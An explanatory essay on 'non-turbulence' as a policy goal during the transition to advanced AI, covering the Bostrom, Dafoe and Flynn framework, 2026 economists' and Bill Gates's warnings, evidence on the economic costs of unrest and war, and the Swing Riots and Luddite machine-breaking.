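# Keeping Political Order During the Transition to Advanced AI

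## What non-turbulence means and why it was proposed as a goal

Non-turbulence is a policy goal for the transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI goes from assisting people to being able to do most economically and politically important work. A government pursuing it tries to avoid excessive losses from turbulence, which is disorder during rapid change that destroys value or prevents cooperation. Turbulence includes failed laws and broken agreements as well as riots and war, but not change or protest as such. A country could lose many of its occupations and see large marches every week without much turbulence, as long as its courts, elections and contracts kept working.

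*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposed non-turbulence as a goal for the transition to superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities. The three wrote it as members of the Governance of AI Program at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A first version dates from 2016, and Oxford University Press published it as a book chapter in 2020. A non-turbulent path "avoids excessive efficiency losses from chaos and conflict", and its political systems can keep stability and order, adapt to change and soften its disruptive effects on society. A country without such political systems could still avoid those losses by luck, but luck is unlikely to be enough over a transition that lasts years. A government will need state capacity, which is the ability to collect taxes, deliver services, enforce law and carry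 out its decisions.

### An aim for people who disagree about politics

The paper asks which aims deserve more weight than usual if superintelligence is coming, whatever a person's politics. It does not try to defend one political theory. It assumes, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence may arrive this century.

Bostrom and colleagues call their method a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions and the arrows are the recommended shifts. Let *X* be the weight a person now gives to some aim, and let *Y* be the special circumstances of a world close to superintelligence. In those circumstances the person should give the aim a new weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case the function adds a fixed amount, so that *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + *c*. Suppose a libertarian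 gives public order a weight of 2 and a conservative gives it 6. If *c* is 1, they move to 3 and 7. They still disagree about how much order matters, but both give it more weight than before. Bostrom and colleagues use the idea qualitatively, without assigning numbers.

The method works only if the arrows show some pattern. If every ideology reacted to superintelligence in its own way, the authors concede, the function would be no better than a lookup table. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary posted online, argued that the same facts may matter in barely related ways to someone who thinks in terms of material consumption and someone who thinks in terms of dignity and relationships. This objection is weaker against non-turbulence than against most aims, since both people lose when contracts fail and streets become unsafe. It is stronger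 when applied to people who want the present order gone, because their arrows may point the other way.

### Disorder as waste

Bostrom and colleagues partly answer this worry by classing non-turbulence as an efficiency aim. They sort twelve aims under four headings (efficiency, allocation, population and process), and efficiency concerns the total benefit available rather than how it is divided. Economists call an outcome inefficient if some other feasible outcome would have left at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An efficiency loss therefore leaves some people worse off than they could have been and makes nobody better off.

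If a strike ends after three months with a 6 percent raise, agreeing to the same raise on the first day would have spared the firm three months of lost output and the workers three months of lost pay. Those losses count as an efficiency loss even though the workers end up better off than before the strike, because the outcome is compared with the best deal that was available. Both sides can therefore have a reason to avoid a conflict even if they completely disagree about who should win.

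The efficiency heading includes three other aims. Expeditious progress means policies that are very likely to lead to safe superintelligence and the wealth it could create, soon enough for people to enjoy the benefits. AI safety means techniques that make a superintelligent system behave as intended, without excessive cost or delay, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. Conditional stabilization means ensuring that some actor can take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, for instance because anyone could build a cheap doomsday device. These measures could include intensive global surveillance, suppression of dangerous knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

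Non-turbulence deals with less spectacular damage, and with damage that can build up well before any single catastrophe.

### How the argument runs

The chapter's one-paragraph case for non-turbulence is that superintelligence would bring change so fast and large that existing institutions would struggle to cope. Old agreements might weaken and long-range planning would become harder, so people and states would miss out on gains from cooperation.

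The paper does not explain why agreements weaken, but agreements depend on forecasts. A five-year wage agreement depends on the expectation that the firm will still need its workers in year five, and a pact between two states depends on a rough forecast of what each could do if it cheated. When nobody can make such forecasts, or when one side expects to become much stronger, a commitment problem can arise, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once its power grows.

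Bostrom and colleagues see two ways for lawmaking within a country to go wrong. Legislators may rush through badly designed rules, or they may write good rules that fall behind the technology and the society they apply to. Hurrying to avoid the second error makes the first more likely. A conditional rule might avoid both, because legislators adopt it in advance, when they have time to think, and it takes effect only if a specified, measurable event occurs.

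The authors think the danger may be even greater between countries. International institutions are weaker, nations share less culture, and states typically need years or decades to develop and implement norms. If a technology changed the balance of power in two or three years, states would not have enough time to do this.

The resulting losses include temporary ones, such as a few years of lower welfare, and a greater chance that the long-term outcome is worse than it needed to be. This long-term risk is why writers concerned with the far future care about orderly lawmaking. Later in the chapter they add that excessive turbulence could reduce the influence of human values on the future. They conclude that, other things equal, turbulence should be "minimized or well-managed".

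This argument is plausible, but little evidence supports it. The paragraph contains no historical cases or data, and nearly every step is qualified with "could" or "might". It also doesn't explain where conflict comes from. In a later handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, Dafoe partly explains this by treating AI as a general purpose technology, like steam or electricity. Such technologies shift wealth and power between groups. Workers, firms and asset owners who foresee a loss may resist the technology or seek political protection, so on this account conflict can begin before any harm occurs. The results have ranged from minor regulations to revolutions. The losses are also hard to identify beforehand, which makes them hard to insure against.

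Dafoe's version also shows that the argument depends little on superintelligence. It assumes large, rapid change and institutions that respond slowly. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near can still accept the argument for a smaller shock and check it against earlier shocks.

### Concentration and permutation

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish turbulence from two changes in the distribution of wealth and influence, concentration and permutation. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one nation, organization or person owns and controls everything. Permutation means that future wealth and influence depend less on present wealth and influence, so rankings change.

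Three landowners with estates worth 50, 30 and 20 can illustrate how turbulence differs from concentration and permutation. If the first lawfully buys much of the others' land, leaving estates worth 80, 15 and 5, the result is concentration, with no disorder or change in rank. If a new crop favours different soils and the same owners now hold 20, 50 and 30, the result is permutation, because the richest owner has become the poorest but the spread between top and bottom is the same. Only the third case, in which a feud burns a tenth of everything and leaves them with 45, 27 and 18, is turbulence. Everyone is poorer, though ranks and shares have not changed.

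The authors do not predict concentration or permutation. They claim that extreme forms of both are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in familiar conditions, and they sketch four reasons:

- People's wages differ less than their incomes from capital. If AI replaces labor and more income goes to the owners of capital, inequality grows.
- The first actor to control a superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage over all others.
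- Radical and unpredictable change rewards lucky bets and ruins established skills and businesses, which reshuffles ranks.
- Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or of wider elites, and take a larger share of national output.

They deal with these effects under allocation, through a separate aim called continuity. Continuity means keeping enough order and institutional stability for people to strike insurance-like bargains while nobody yet knows who will win, and allowing no more concentration or permutation than necessary.

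Separating destruction from redistribution matters because redistribution has winners. As the paper notes, if everyone swapped places at random, those who began poor would on average gain, leaving aside the social disruption. A poor person could reasonably welcome that, whereas nobody has a reason to welcome pure destruction. Real events mix the two. A revolution both destroys and redistributes value, and its supporters may think the redistribution justifies the destruction.

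### What the definition leaves open

The word "excessive" has no stated threshold. "Minimized" and "well-managed" are also different standards, since a government that minimizes disorder will try to stop strikes that a government managing disorder would allow. A loss could reasonably be called excessive when preventing it would have done less harm than the loss itself. But if the firm in the strike example would never have offered 6 percent without a strike, then a peaceful raise on the first day was not an available deal, and the three months were necessary to get any raise. Whether a disturbance counts as waste depends on what people could otherwise have obtained, and they will rarely agree about that.

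The definition also leaves open whose order should last, since it refers to "political systems" without specifying whether a dictatorship's system deserves to last as much as a democracy's. The authors aim for rough neutrality among common views and among the private interests of "influential actors", a phrase that omits people with no influence. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* takes continuity to mean policies that do more to sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power. This reading is harsher than the original wording, but natural.

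The four efficiency aims can also conflict, and the paper does not rank them. Faster progress may bring more disorder, and safety work may require delay. The surveillance that conditional stabilization might require closely resembles the automated security that the paper lists as a cause of concentrated power. Used badly, such surveillance could also produce lock-in, in which a government, institution or set of values becomes very hard to change. The qualifier "other things equal" matters a good deal here, because other things will seldom be equal in a fast transition.

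### Four kinds of stability

Some of the confusion comes from the word "stability", which can refer to at least four things.

Public order is stable when people can live and work without violence and the authorities enforce the law. Some forms of social unrest, meaning collective action outside routine politics, threaten public order, such as riots and attacks, but peaceful demonstrations and most strikes do not. A government is stable when the same people stay in office. A constitution is stable when the rules for gaining and using power stay the same, and policy is stable when laws and programs stay the same.

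Countries often have one kind of political stability without another. Postwar Italy went through dozens of governments under one constitution. Sweden replaced its constitution in the 1970s without disorder. New Zealand overturned much of its economic policy after 1984 while its political system carried on. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria stayed in office through more than a decade of civil war.

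Non-turbulence is best read as the goal of maintaining public order and keeping institutions reliable enough for people to make and keep agreements. It cannot mean keeping policy fixed, because the definition requires successful adaptation. Nor can it mean keeping the constitution fixed, since Bostrom and colleagues say elsewhere in the chapter that the ability to make constitutional changes quickly may be desirable. They also count a regime that no longer needs public support among the dangers, so keeping a particular government in office is not part of the goal. A minister who defends a measure in the name of stability should have to say whether it protects public order, existing policy, the constitution or the government.

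### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

When the first version appeared in 2016, mostly specialists discussed the prospect of economic change on this scale. By mid-2026, prominent economists had taken it up. On July 13, 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presented it with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

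The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement (people losing jobs or income because a machine or AI system now does the work) as a risk, and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" now. Korinek's own comment comes closest to the argument about turbulence. He says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

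The statement is weak evidence, and its organizers did not offer it as proof. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions, and UVA Darden (2026), Korinek's business school, calls it one contribution to an unsettled debate. The statement doesn't mention unrest or political order, and it names no specific measure. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection is relevant to non-turbulence because hasty and ill-conceived regulation is one of the harms the goal is supposed to prevent. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, replied in effect that leaving AI alone is also a choice, because developers already have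 an agenda that displaces people from meaningful work.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and long an optimist about technology, has been blunter. In his August 2026 essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) wrote that even under the best circumstances the transition would be among the most turbulent times in history. He reasons that the American move from farm to office work took several generations and created new jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can come into use quickly and can replace that thought. Gates also wants governments to design new institutions before disruption forces them into "crisis mode", and the leading AI countries to agree on norms before competition makes cooperation harder. Bostrom and colleagues had made much the same two points about hasty domestic policy and slow international cooperation.

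The figure of two decades comes from an interview on the podcast *Decoder*, broadcast on October 22, 2026, in which Gates described the next 20 years as extremely turbulent for jobs and distribution (Huxiu, *比尔·盖茨最新访谈*, 2026). Gates treats the number as an estimate that depends on the pace of innovation and on whether authorities regulate the speed of AI's growth (Kitson, *Gates warns of major economic consequences of artificial intelligence*, 2026), so policy could change the forecast. The forecast also doesn't explain how this turbulence would lead to political disorder. The three main risks in the essay are vanishing jobs, more capable criminals and stunted child development (Pringle, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, 2026), and none of these is political disorder in itself. For scale, Gates points to the United States in 1933, when roughly a quarter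 of workers had no job. American democracy survived that decade, but German democracy, also facing mass unemployment, did not.

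## Measuring disorder and what it costs

No statistic directly measures how turbulent a transition is. The available data cover events such as marches, coups and newspaper articles about uncertainty. The loss from disorder depends on what would have happened without it, so economists estimate it by comparing countries that had such events with countries that did not.

### Counting events

Much of this research uses the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which Arthur Banks launched in 1979. Its compilers count the strikes, riots, demonstrations, coups and government crises reported in the daily *New York Times* for each country and year. Matta, Bleaney and Appleton (2021) point out in *The Economic Impact of Political Instability and Mass Civil Protest* that these data record whether a crisis happened but not how severe it was.

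The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) is more detailed. Its researchers record each event's date, place, participants and any reported deaths, and they separate peaceful protests from riots. ACLED began with Africa and reached worldwide coverage only in the early 2020s, so for many countries it has few earlier years to compare with the present.

Simple counts of protest events can be a very misleading measure of disorder. Suppose one country has fifty peaceful marches in a year and another has two riots that kill forty people. Counting events makes the first country look 25 times as disorderly, although it may have lost nothing. Matta and colleagues describe work by Richard Jong-A-Pin, who took 25 indicators of instability from earlier studies and found that they fell into four groups: political violence, mass protest, structural features such as ethnic diversity, and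 regime crises such as coups. Only regime crises had a robust negative effect on growth, which an index combining all four groups would hide.

Counts also depend on where reporters are. In *Political Instability and Economic Growth*, Alesina, Ozler and colleagues (1992) found that governments changed in 21 percent of country-years in Africa between 1960 and 1982, the lowest rate of any region, compared with 39 percent in industrial countries. They thought African events were probably underreported. Regular elections in rich democracies must also explain part of the gap, so a raw count of changes in government is a poor measure of disorder.

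### Counting newspaper articles

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) Reported Social Unrest Index measures press coverage of unrest instead of counting events. *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of monthly series for 130 countries, available with almost no lag. The index counts articles from major English-language newspapers and networks in the United States, Britain and Canada that link a country to protests, riots or revolutions, excluding very short items and pieces about the anniversaries of old unrest. It then compares each month's count with the country's average and adjusts for the total volume of news. If a country that usually gets 20 such articles gets 60 in a month when the total number of articles is 20 percent above normal, its coverage of unrest is 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5 times the usual level. A month counts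 as an "event" if coverage peaks at a level that is extreme for that country, for example four standard deviations above its average.

Hadzi-Vaskov, Pienknagura and Ricci (2021), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Social Unrest*, report that these events closely match independent timelines for more than a dozen countries. They also warn that the index does not measure severity. Chile's reading of 4,000 in late 2019 was extreme for Chile, but it does not mean the unrest there was worse than in France or Lebanon. Because the index compares each country with itself, it avoids some of the bias towards places that reporters like to cover. Labelling errors can still occur because some media sources confuse mainland China with Hong Kong, according to the IMF's *Reported Social Unrest Index (RSUI)* data page.

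The events also have different causes. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues tried to sort 836 of them by cause, and classed 490 as political or electoral, 101 as social and economic, and 40 as both. They could not clearly identify the cause of the other 205. The same problem would make it hard to measure AI's effect on unrest with this index, since a spike does not show whether people were protesting about lost jobs or a disputed election.

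The index gives a recent baseline. Barrett and Bae (2023), in *Reported Social Unrest Index*, found that the share of countries with major unrest had been stable since March 2022. Barrett (2024), in *Reported Social Unrest Index*, found that the worldwide level stayed broadly stable over the following year, with major events concentrated in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. A sustained rise above that level would be a reason to look closer but not proof of more unrest, because the method assumes that journalists devote a roughly constant share of their work to unrest, and a large increase in machine-written articles could change that share.

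The Economic Policy Uncertainty index, built by the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, applies a similar technique to doubts about government policy. For the United States, they count articles in ten large newspapers that contain a word about the economy, a word about uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation", and divide by the total number of articles. Of these measures, it comes closest to capturing the worry that people will be unable to plan. But the index can also rise because newspapers write about uncertainty while a legislature debates a good reform, and it may barely move when a bad law passes quickly and without argument.

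An analyst would therefore do better to track several measures separately than to rely on one number. Deaths and property damage from riots are evidence that public order is failing. More frequent peaceful marches are evidence of discontent, which may or may not come with losses. Coups and collapsed governments need a separate count, as do some events that the main indices leave out, such as laws that legislators have to repeal within a year or two and agreements that one side abandons.

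### What instability does to growth

Countries with unstable politics tend to grow slowly. Disorder may disrupt business, but a bad economy may also bring down a government.

In a study published in 1996, Alesina and colleagues tried to separate the two using data on 113 countries from 1950 to 1982. They defined instability as the chance that the government would change in a given year, through a coup or an ordinary transfer of power. In a simple comparison of 98 countries, those where this chance was 10 percentage points higher had annual growth per person about 1.1 percentage points lower. That is a large difference, given average growth of 2.4 percent in their data, but the comparison does not establish the direction of causation.

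They then estimated growth and changes of government jointly. They used school enrolment to isolate variation in growth, and earlier government changes and cabinet reshuffles to isolate variation in instability. Instability still lowered growth, though less clearly in data that began in 1960. Low growth did not make a change of government more likely in the same year, except when the change was a coup. This is decent evidence against the reverse explanation, that low growth causes instability, but it holds only if last year's change of government affects this year's growth solely by making another change more likely. A coup could easily hurt the next year's economy in other ways.

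Aisen and Veiga (2013), in *How does political instability affect economic growth?*, reached a similar result with up to 169 countries and five-year periods from 1960 to 2004. Their method uses past values of each variable to stand in for present ones, on the reasoning that a current slump did not cause earlier instability. This reasoning weakens if governments fall because people foresee a slump. Matta and colleagues add that five-year averages blur the timing, because when a crisis starts in the fifth year, much of its damage shows up in the next period.

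Both studies are mainly about how long governments last, and maximizing that is not the goal of non-turbulence. The IMF study by Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues is more relevant. It covers 89 countries from 1990 to 2019, excluding fragile states. It tracks each country's GDP (its total output) quarter by quarter after an unrest event, controlling for the country's earlier growth and for conditions common to all countries. On average, GDP fell by about 0.6 percent immediately and was about 1 percent lower after a year. Services and manufacturing shrank, but farming did not. In a related test, GDP did not fall after a rise in unrest in countries with a strong rule of law, but it was 0.4 percent lower after six quarters in countries with a weak one.

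They checked for reverse causation in three ways:

- Growth had been weak before only 28 percent of the events, and GDP fell by about 1 percent even when growth had been normal.
- Budget cuts can cause both protest and recession, but GDP also fell in countries that had made no large cuts.
- Unrest often spreads across borders, so they used unrest in nearby countries to predict the part of a country's unrest that its own economy had not caused. The loss remained.

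The first two checks are fairly convincing. The third is weaker, because disorder in a neighboring country can also reduce a country's trade directly, and a shared shock such as a jump in food prices could hit the whole region. The method removes conditions common to all countries, so it measures how much worse a troubled country does than calm ones. If AI unsettled most countries at the same time, there would be few calm ones to trade with or borrow from, and the loss could be larger than the method estimates.

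Matta and colleagues found much bigger losses when unrest coincided with a crisis of government. For each of 48 regime crises between 1970 and 2011, they built a "synthetic" country, a weighted average of other countries whose output had tracked the real country's before the crisis. In crises with mass protest, output per person was 4.3 percent below the synthetic country's in the first year and 13.5 percent below after five years, although by then only 19 of the 32 usable cases remained. Crises without mass protest brought no lasting loss on average, but only eight of those cases were usable.

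Protest did not necessarily cause the damage. As Matta and colleagues acknowledge, it may be a symptom of a deeper crisis. Their sample includes Indonesia and Greece, where the financial crises that sent people into the streets probably also caused much of the large losses. Comparing these countries with a synthetic country built from calmer economies cannot separate the effects of protest from those of the financial crisis.

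### What a war costs

The evidence on war is better, because many wars start for reasons unrelated to the previous year's economy. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) combines economic data for 60 countries from 1870 to 2023 with the locations of wars between and within states. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting takes place falls by almost 10 percent. It reaches its lowest point after about four years and recovers fully after about twelve. Prices rise by about 20 percent. Countries that stay out of the war also lose output if they trade heavily with the place where it is fought. A country whose imports from there equal 3 percent of its GDP loses about 2 percent of its output.

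Growth tends to be slow before civil wars and other wars that are not between states, so some of the economic weakness after they begin might have happened anyway. Federle and colleagues found no such pattern before wars between states. They also read the history of each of those wars, and their results hardly changed when they dropped six in which a short-term economic slump seemed to matter. It is therefore reasonable to think that wars between states cause the weakness that follows them, although leaders may act on expectations about future growth, which past data do not show.

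The estimate depends heavily on which wars it includes. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024), in a draft of *The Price of War* limited to wars between states, put the average fall in output at 20 percent. Schularick (2024), in *The price of war*, counted only wars with more than 10,000 casualties and found a fall of 33.9 percent at the worst point. Averages are also misleading for war, because casualties in the 2026 data average 1.65 percent of the population while the median is 0.15 percent. Since the estimated loss grows in proportion to casualties, the median war would reduce output by less than 1 percent.

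### Which losses the estimates capture

Direct destruction is the most visible loss, and GDP records it poorly. GDP measures what a country produces in a year, so a burned shop lowers it only through lost sales, and rebuilding the shop raises it. Federle and colleagues address this problem for war by tracking the stock of buildings and machines, which shrinks by more than 4 percent within eight years, though some of that decline reflects investment that never took place. Deaths and injuries lower GDP only by reducing the number of people working.

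Economic theory stresses deterred investment more than any other loss from disorder. Investors who do not know what the next government will tax or seize may wait or send their money abroad. The evidence is less clear. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues found that consumption fell significantly after unrest but investment did not, which suggests that people put off purchases more than firms abandoned the country. Aisen and Veiga found that instability reduced economic growth mainly by slowing productivity growth and less by reducing capital. Baker, Bloom and Davis found that jumps in policy uncertainty came before falls in American investment, but the same bad news may have caused both.

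Researchers have measured lost cooperation only in international trade. In a country at war, exports and imports each eventually fall by about 3 percent of prewar GDP. Nobody can count the treaties that governments never tried to negotiate or the ten-year contracts that firms replaced with one-year contracts. Alesina and colleagues mention models of a similar loss inside government, in which leaders who expect to lose office deliberately leave their successors a worse situation.

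There is no estimate of the damage done by bad decisions made in haste. A poorly designed law may lower productivity for decades, and some of that damage could be included in the productivity losses that Aisen and Veiga found, but their data cannot separate it from the effects of strikes or capital flight. Bostrom and colleagues based their case for non-turbulence largely on failed cooperation and bad lawmaking, so the published figures mainly measure the losses that were least important to their case.

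### An illustrative calculation

The estimates can still help a government decide whether to worry more about frequent unrest or a rare war. The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Each is the yearly chance of an event multiplied by its total cost, as a share of one year's GDP.

If the chance of a major unrest event is 20 percent each year, which is roughly in line with the 836 events in the IMF study, and each event lowers GDP by 1 percent for two years, then each event costs 2 percent of a year's GDP. The expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percent of GDP a year.

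Federle and colleagues found that a country is the site of a war in 6 percent of years. An average war lasts three years, so the chance that one starts in a given year is about 2 percent. If output falls steadily to 10 percent below normal in year four, recovers to 5 percent below in year eight and returns to normal in year twelve, the losses add up to about 60 percent of a year's GDP. The expected loss is therefore 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 percent of GDP a year.

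| Assumptions | Unrest (% of GDP a year) | War (% of GDP a year) | War's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 1.2 | 75% |
| Unrest three times as frequent | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| War twice as likely | 0.4 | 2.4 | 86% |
| Very safe country, 0.1% chance of war | 0.4 | 0.06 | 13% |
| Large wars only, 1.3% chance | 0.4 | 2.6 | 87% |
| Each loss from unrest lasts ten years | 2.0 | 1.2 | 38% |

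The row for large wars uses Schularick's figures for both the chance and the depth of the loss, with the same recovery path. It treats 1.3 percent as the chance that a war starts, which is too high if some of the years counted in that figure were the second or third year of a war.

In the starting case, war does more expected harm than unrest even though it is ten times rarer, and a few terrible wars account for nearly all of that harm. Median war casualties are 0.15 percent and the mean is 1.65 percent, so the less deadly half of wars contributes at most about 5 percent of the total. With the same harm per event, unrest becomes the larger risk for a country whose chance of war is below about 0.7 percent a year, or one war every 150 years. A government that ended all unrest but raised its annual chance of war from 2 to 2.7 percent in the process would gain nothing overall.

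The last row changes the answer without changing any probability. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues followed GDP for only six quarters after an event, and it had not recovered by then. Whether unrest is a minor or a major cost depends on what GDP does in the years after that.

Taken at face value, the yearly losses that Matta and colleagues found after regime crises with mass protest add up to about 56 percent of a year's GDP over six years, nearly as much as an average war. Such crises are rare. Matta and colleagues started from 76 regime crises of all kinds in 42 years, or about one per country every hundred years. But even at a 1 percent chance a year, the expected loss is about 0.6 percent of GDP a year, more than the 0.4 percent for ordinary unrest. Part of that loss surely comes from the economic troubles behind the crises. Even so, a government with limited attention has more reason to look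 for protests that could bring down the political system than to track the number of protests.

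## When past technological change led to unrest

Machines have taken over people's work for more than two centuries, and large-scale violence has rarely followed. Comparing places where workers rioted with places where they lost similar work quietly can help show what turns displacement into disorder. The best such comparison comes from the English countryside in 1830.

### The Swing Riots

Before mechanization, English farm laborers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating harvested grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. This work supplied up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it spread slowly until about 1810, when prices fell and the machines became more reliable. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, so farmers needed fewer workers. They could also pay less, because women and boys could feed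 the machine.

On August 24, 1830, about two dozen men attacked a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent. Their group had warned local farmers to stop using the machines. A court gave the first machine-breakers four days in jail, although the law allowed seven years' transportation to a penal colony. Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that laborers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication, and the protests spread through southern and eastern England that autumn. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting, attacks on officials and machine-breaking. Many crowds also demanded higher wages, more poor relief or lower church tithes, and farmers received threatening letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". The government sent in troops, and the courts executed 19 people, imprisoned 644 and transported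 505.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used data on 9,674 parishes to test how far threshing machines were to blame for the riots. They counted the machines using farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and surveys of agriculture. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one. This goes against the view of the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues that other writers had "greatly exaggerated" laborers' fear of machines (quoted in Caprettini and Voth, 2018, *Rage against the machines*).

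Even so, nearly three-quarters of the parishes with recorded machines had no riot. Only about 5 percent of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes with riots had none on record. Some of those parishes surely had machines that no newspaper mentioned, but many people must have rioted over other things.

### Using soil to isolate the cause

The simple comparison could mislead because large farms might have both bought more machines and treated their laborers worse, and the poor treatment could have caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth used soil because they needed a factor that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots.

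Early threshing machines were worth buying only for wheat. In England, wheat grew better on light soils than on wet, heavy clay, so farmers on light soil had more reason to buy a machine. These soil differences existed long before the unrest over threshing. If soil affected riots only by affecting the number of machines, then machines must have caused any extra riots on light soil. Economists call a factor used this way an instrument.

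After adjusting for population density, distance from the first riot and several other differences, parishes with only heavy soil averaged 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 riots per machine. The estimate ranges from 6.4 to 6.6 depending on the adjustments, while the simple correlation gives less than 0.4.

Part of this gap may arise because farmers who expected trouble avoided buying machines, which would hide some of the effect in a simple comparison. The records also miss most machines. Laborers attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them. A simple comparison therefore counts many parishes with machines as having none, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were.

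The missing machines probably inflate the larger estimate as well. If the records include only one machine in nine, 6.4 riots per recorded machine becomes about 0.7 per real machine. The larger estimate also cannot apply to every recorded machine, because 6.4 riots for each of the roughly 600 machines would make about 3,840 riots, and the data contain only 2,980. The estimate covers only parishes where soil determined whether farmers bought a machine. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), a working paper that preceded the article, suggests that machines did the most harm in those parishes, because wheat farms hired many people in summer and left them idle in winter.

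That suggestion points to a weakness in the method, because soil could have affected riots directly. Wheat parishes with many idle laborers might have been more likely to riot in a bad winter even without machines. Caprettini and Voth reply that soil did not predict unrest before 1830, but they found only 679 earlier incidents of arson and machine-breaking in seven decades, too few to test this well. Their other check is more reassuring, since the direct effect of soil would have to account for about three-quarters of the whole relationship before the result lost statistical significance. It is reasonable to conclude that threshing machines caused riots, but not to rely on the estimated number of riots per machine.

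### Why some parishes rioted and others did not

Machines had only about a third as much effect on unrest in the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Both results are only suggestive, because soil predicted the presence of machines too weakly within these smaller groups and Caprettini and Voth had to rely on simple correlations.

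Parishes with more men relative to women in 1801 had presumably sent fewer men to fight Napoleon, and they also had fewer riots in 1830. Riots were more common close to the village where they began, which suggests people copied their neighbors.

Threshing machines help to explain where people rioted in 1830, but harvests, slumps and politics better explain the timing. Griffin points out that many of the machines had been in use for years. In West Sussex, laborers attacked them almost four decades after the county got its first threshing mill. The summer of 1830 was unusually wet, the harvest was poor, and news arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Earlier attacks on threshing machines also came during hard times. The wave of 1816 coincided with the return of nearly a third of a million soldiers, when there were already too few jobs, and the wave of 1822 came in the worst year of a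 farming depression.

### Whether the riots slowed technology

Voth and Caprettini's working paper also claimed that adoption of new machines and patenting slowed "for decades" in the areas where people had rioted. In its 2019 revision, a parish at the average distance from a machine-breaking riot, 32 kilometers, had a third more patenting inventors and 42 percent more labor-saving farm machinery than a parish where one had occurred. But the patent records stop in 1843 and the machine advertisements in 1853, so "decades" overstates the evidence on patents. The patent comparison also leaves out parishes near manufacturing centers, where inventors registered about three-quarters of all patents.

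*Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019) dropped the claim from its abstract shortly before publication. The claim was still there in October 2019 but not in the version dated that December, and the published article does not report it. Caprettini and Voth may have cut it for length, since the journal specializes in short papers. The omission doesn't refute the claim, but it shouldn't be cited as an established result.

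Other evidence suggests that unrest slowed the use of new machines but encouraged invention. According to Griffin, farmers who repaired or replaced their broken threshing machines risked arson, and in many districts the machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, compared strike reports in *The Times* with patents in each English industry from 1790 to 1850. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents in that industry, and 2.3 percent more in textiles. In one famous case, factory owners facing a spinners' strike hired the inventor Richard Roberts to build a spinning machine that needed less skilled labor. He patented it in 1825, and spinners' wages fell.

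Strikes differ from riots, and urban employers had more money for inventors than farmers did. Still, rural violence most likely delayed one machine in some districts for about ten years, and there is little reason to think it slowed invention in the country as a whole.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in the name of a mythical General Ludd. "Luddite" now means a person who hates new technology, but their complaints were mostly narrower. The machine-breaking began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose trade had used knitting frames for two hundred years.

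Early in 1811 knitters slipped into workshops, removed wires from the knitting frames and left them in churches. They offered to return the wires if employers paid fair prices, in cash, and hired only workers who had served an apprenticeship. When employers refused, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames in one night. That November a group broke into the house of a hosier (a stocking manufacturer) and smashed all his wide frames, which let employers replace men with lower-paid women, but left the standard frames alone. Griffin calls such tactics "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase from the historian Eric Hobsbawm. In Yorkshire the workers' aim was closer to the modern meaning of "Luddite". They attacked shearing frames, which finished cloth in place of skilled men working by hand.

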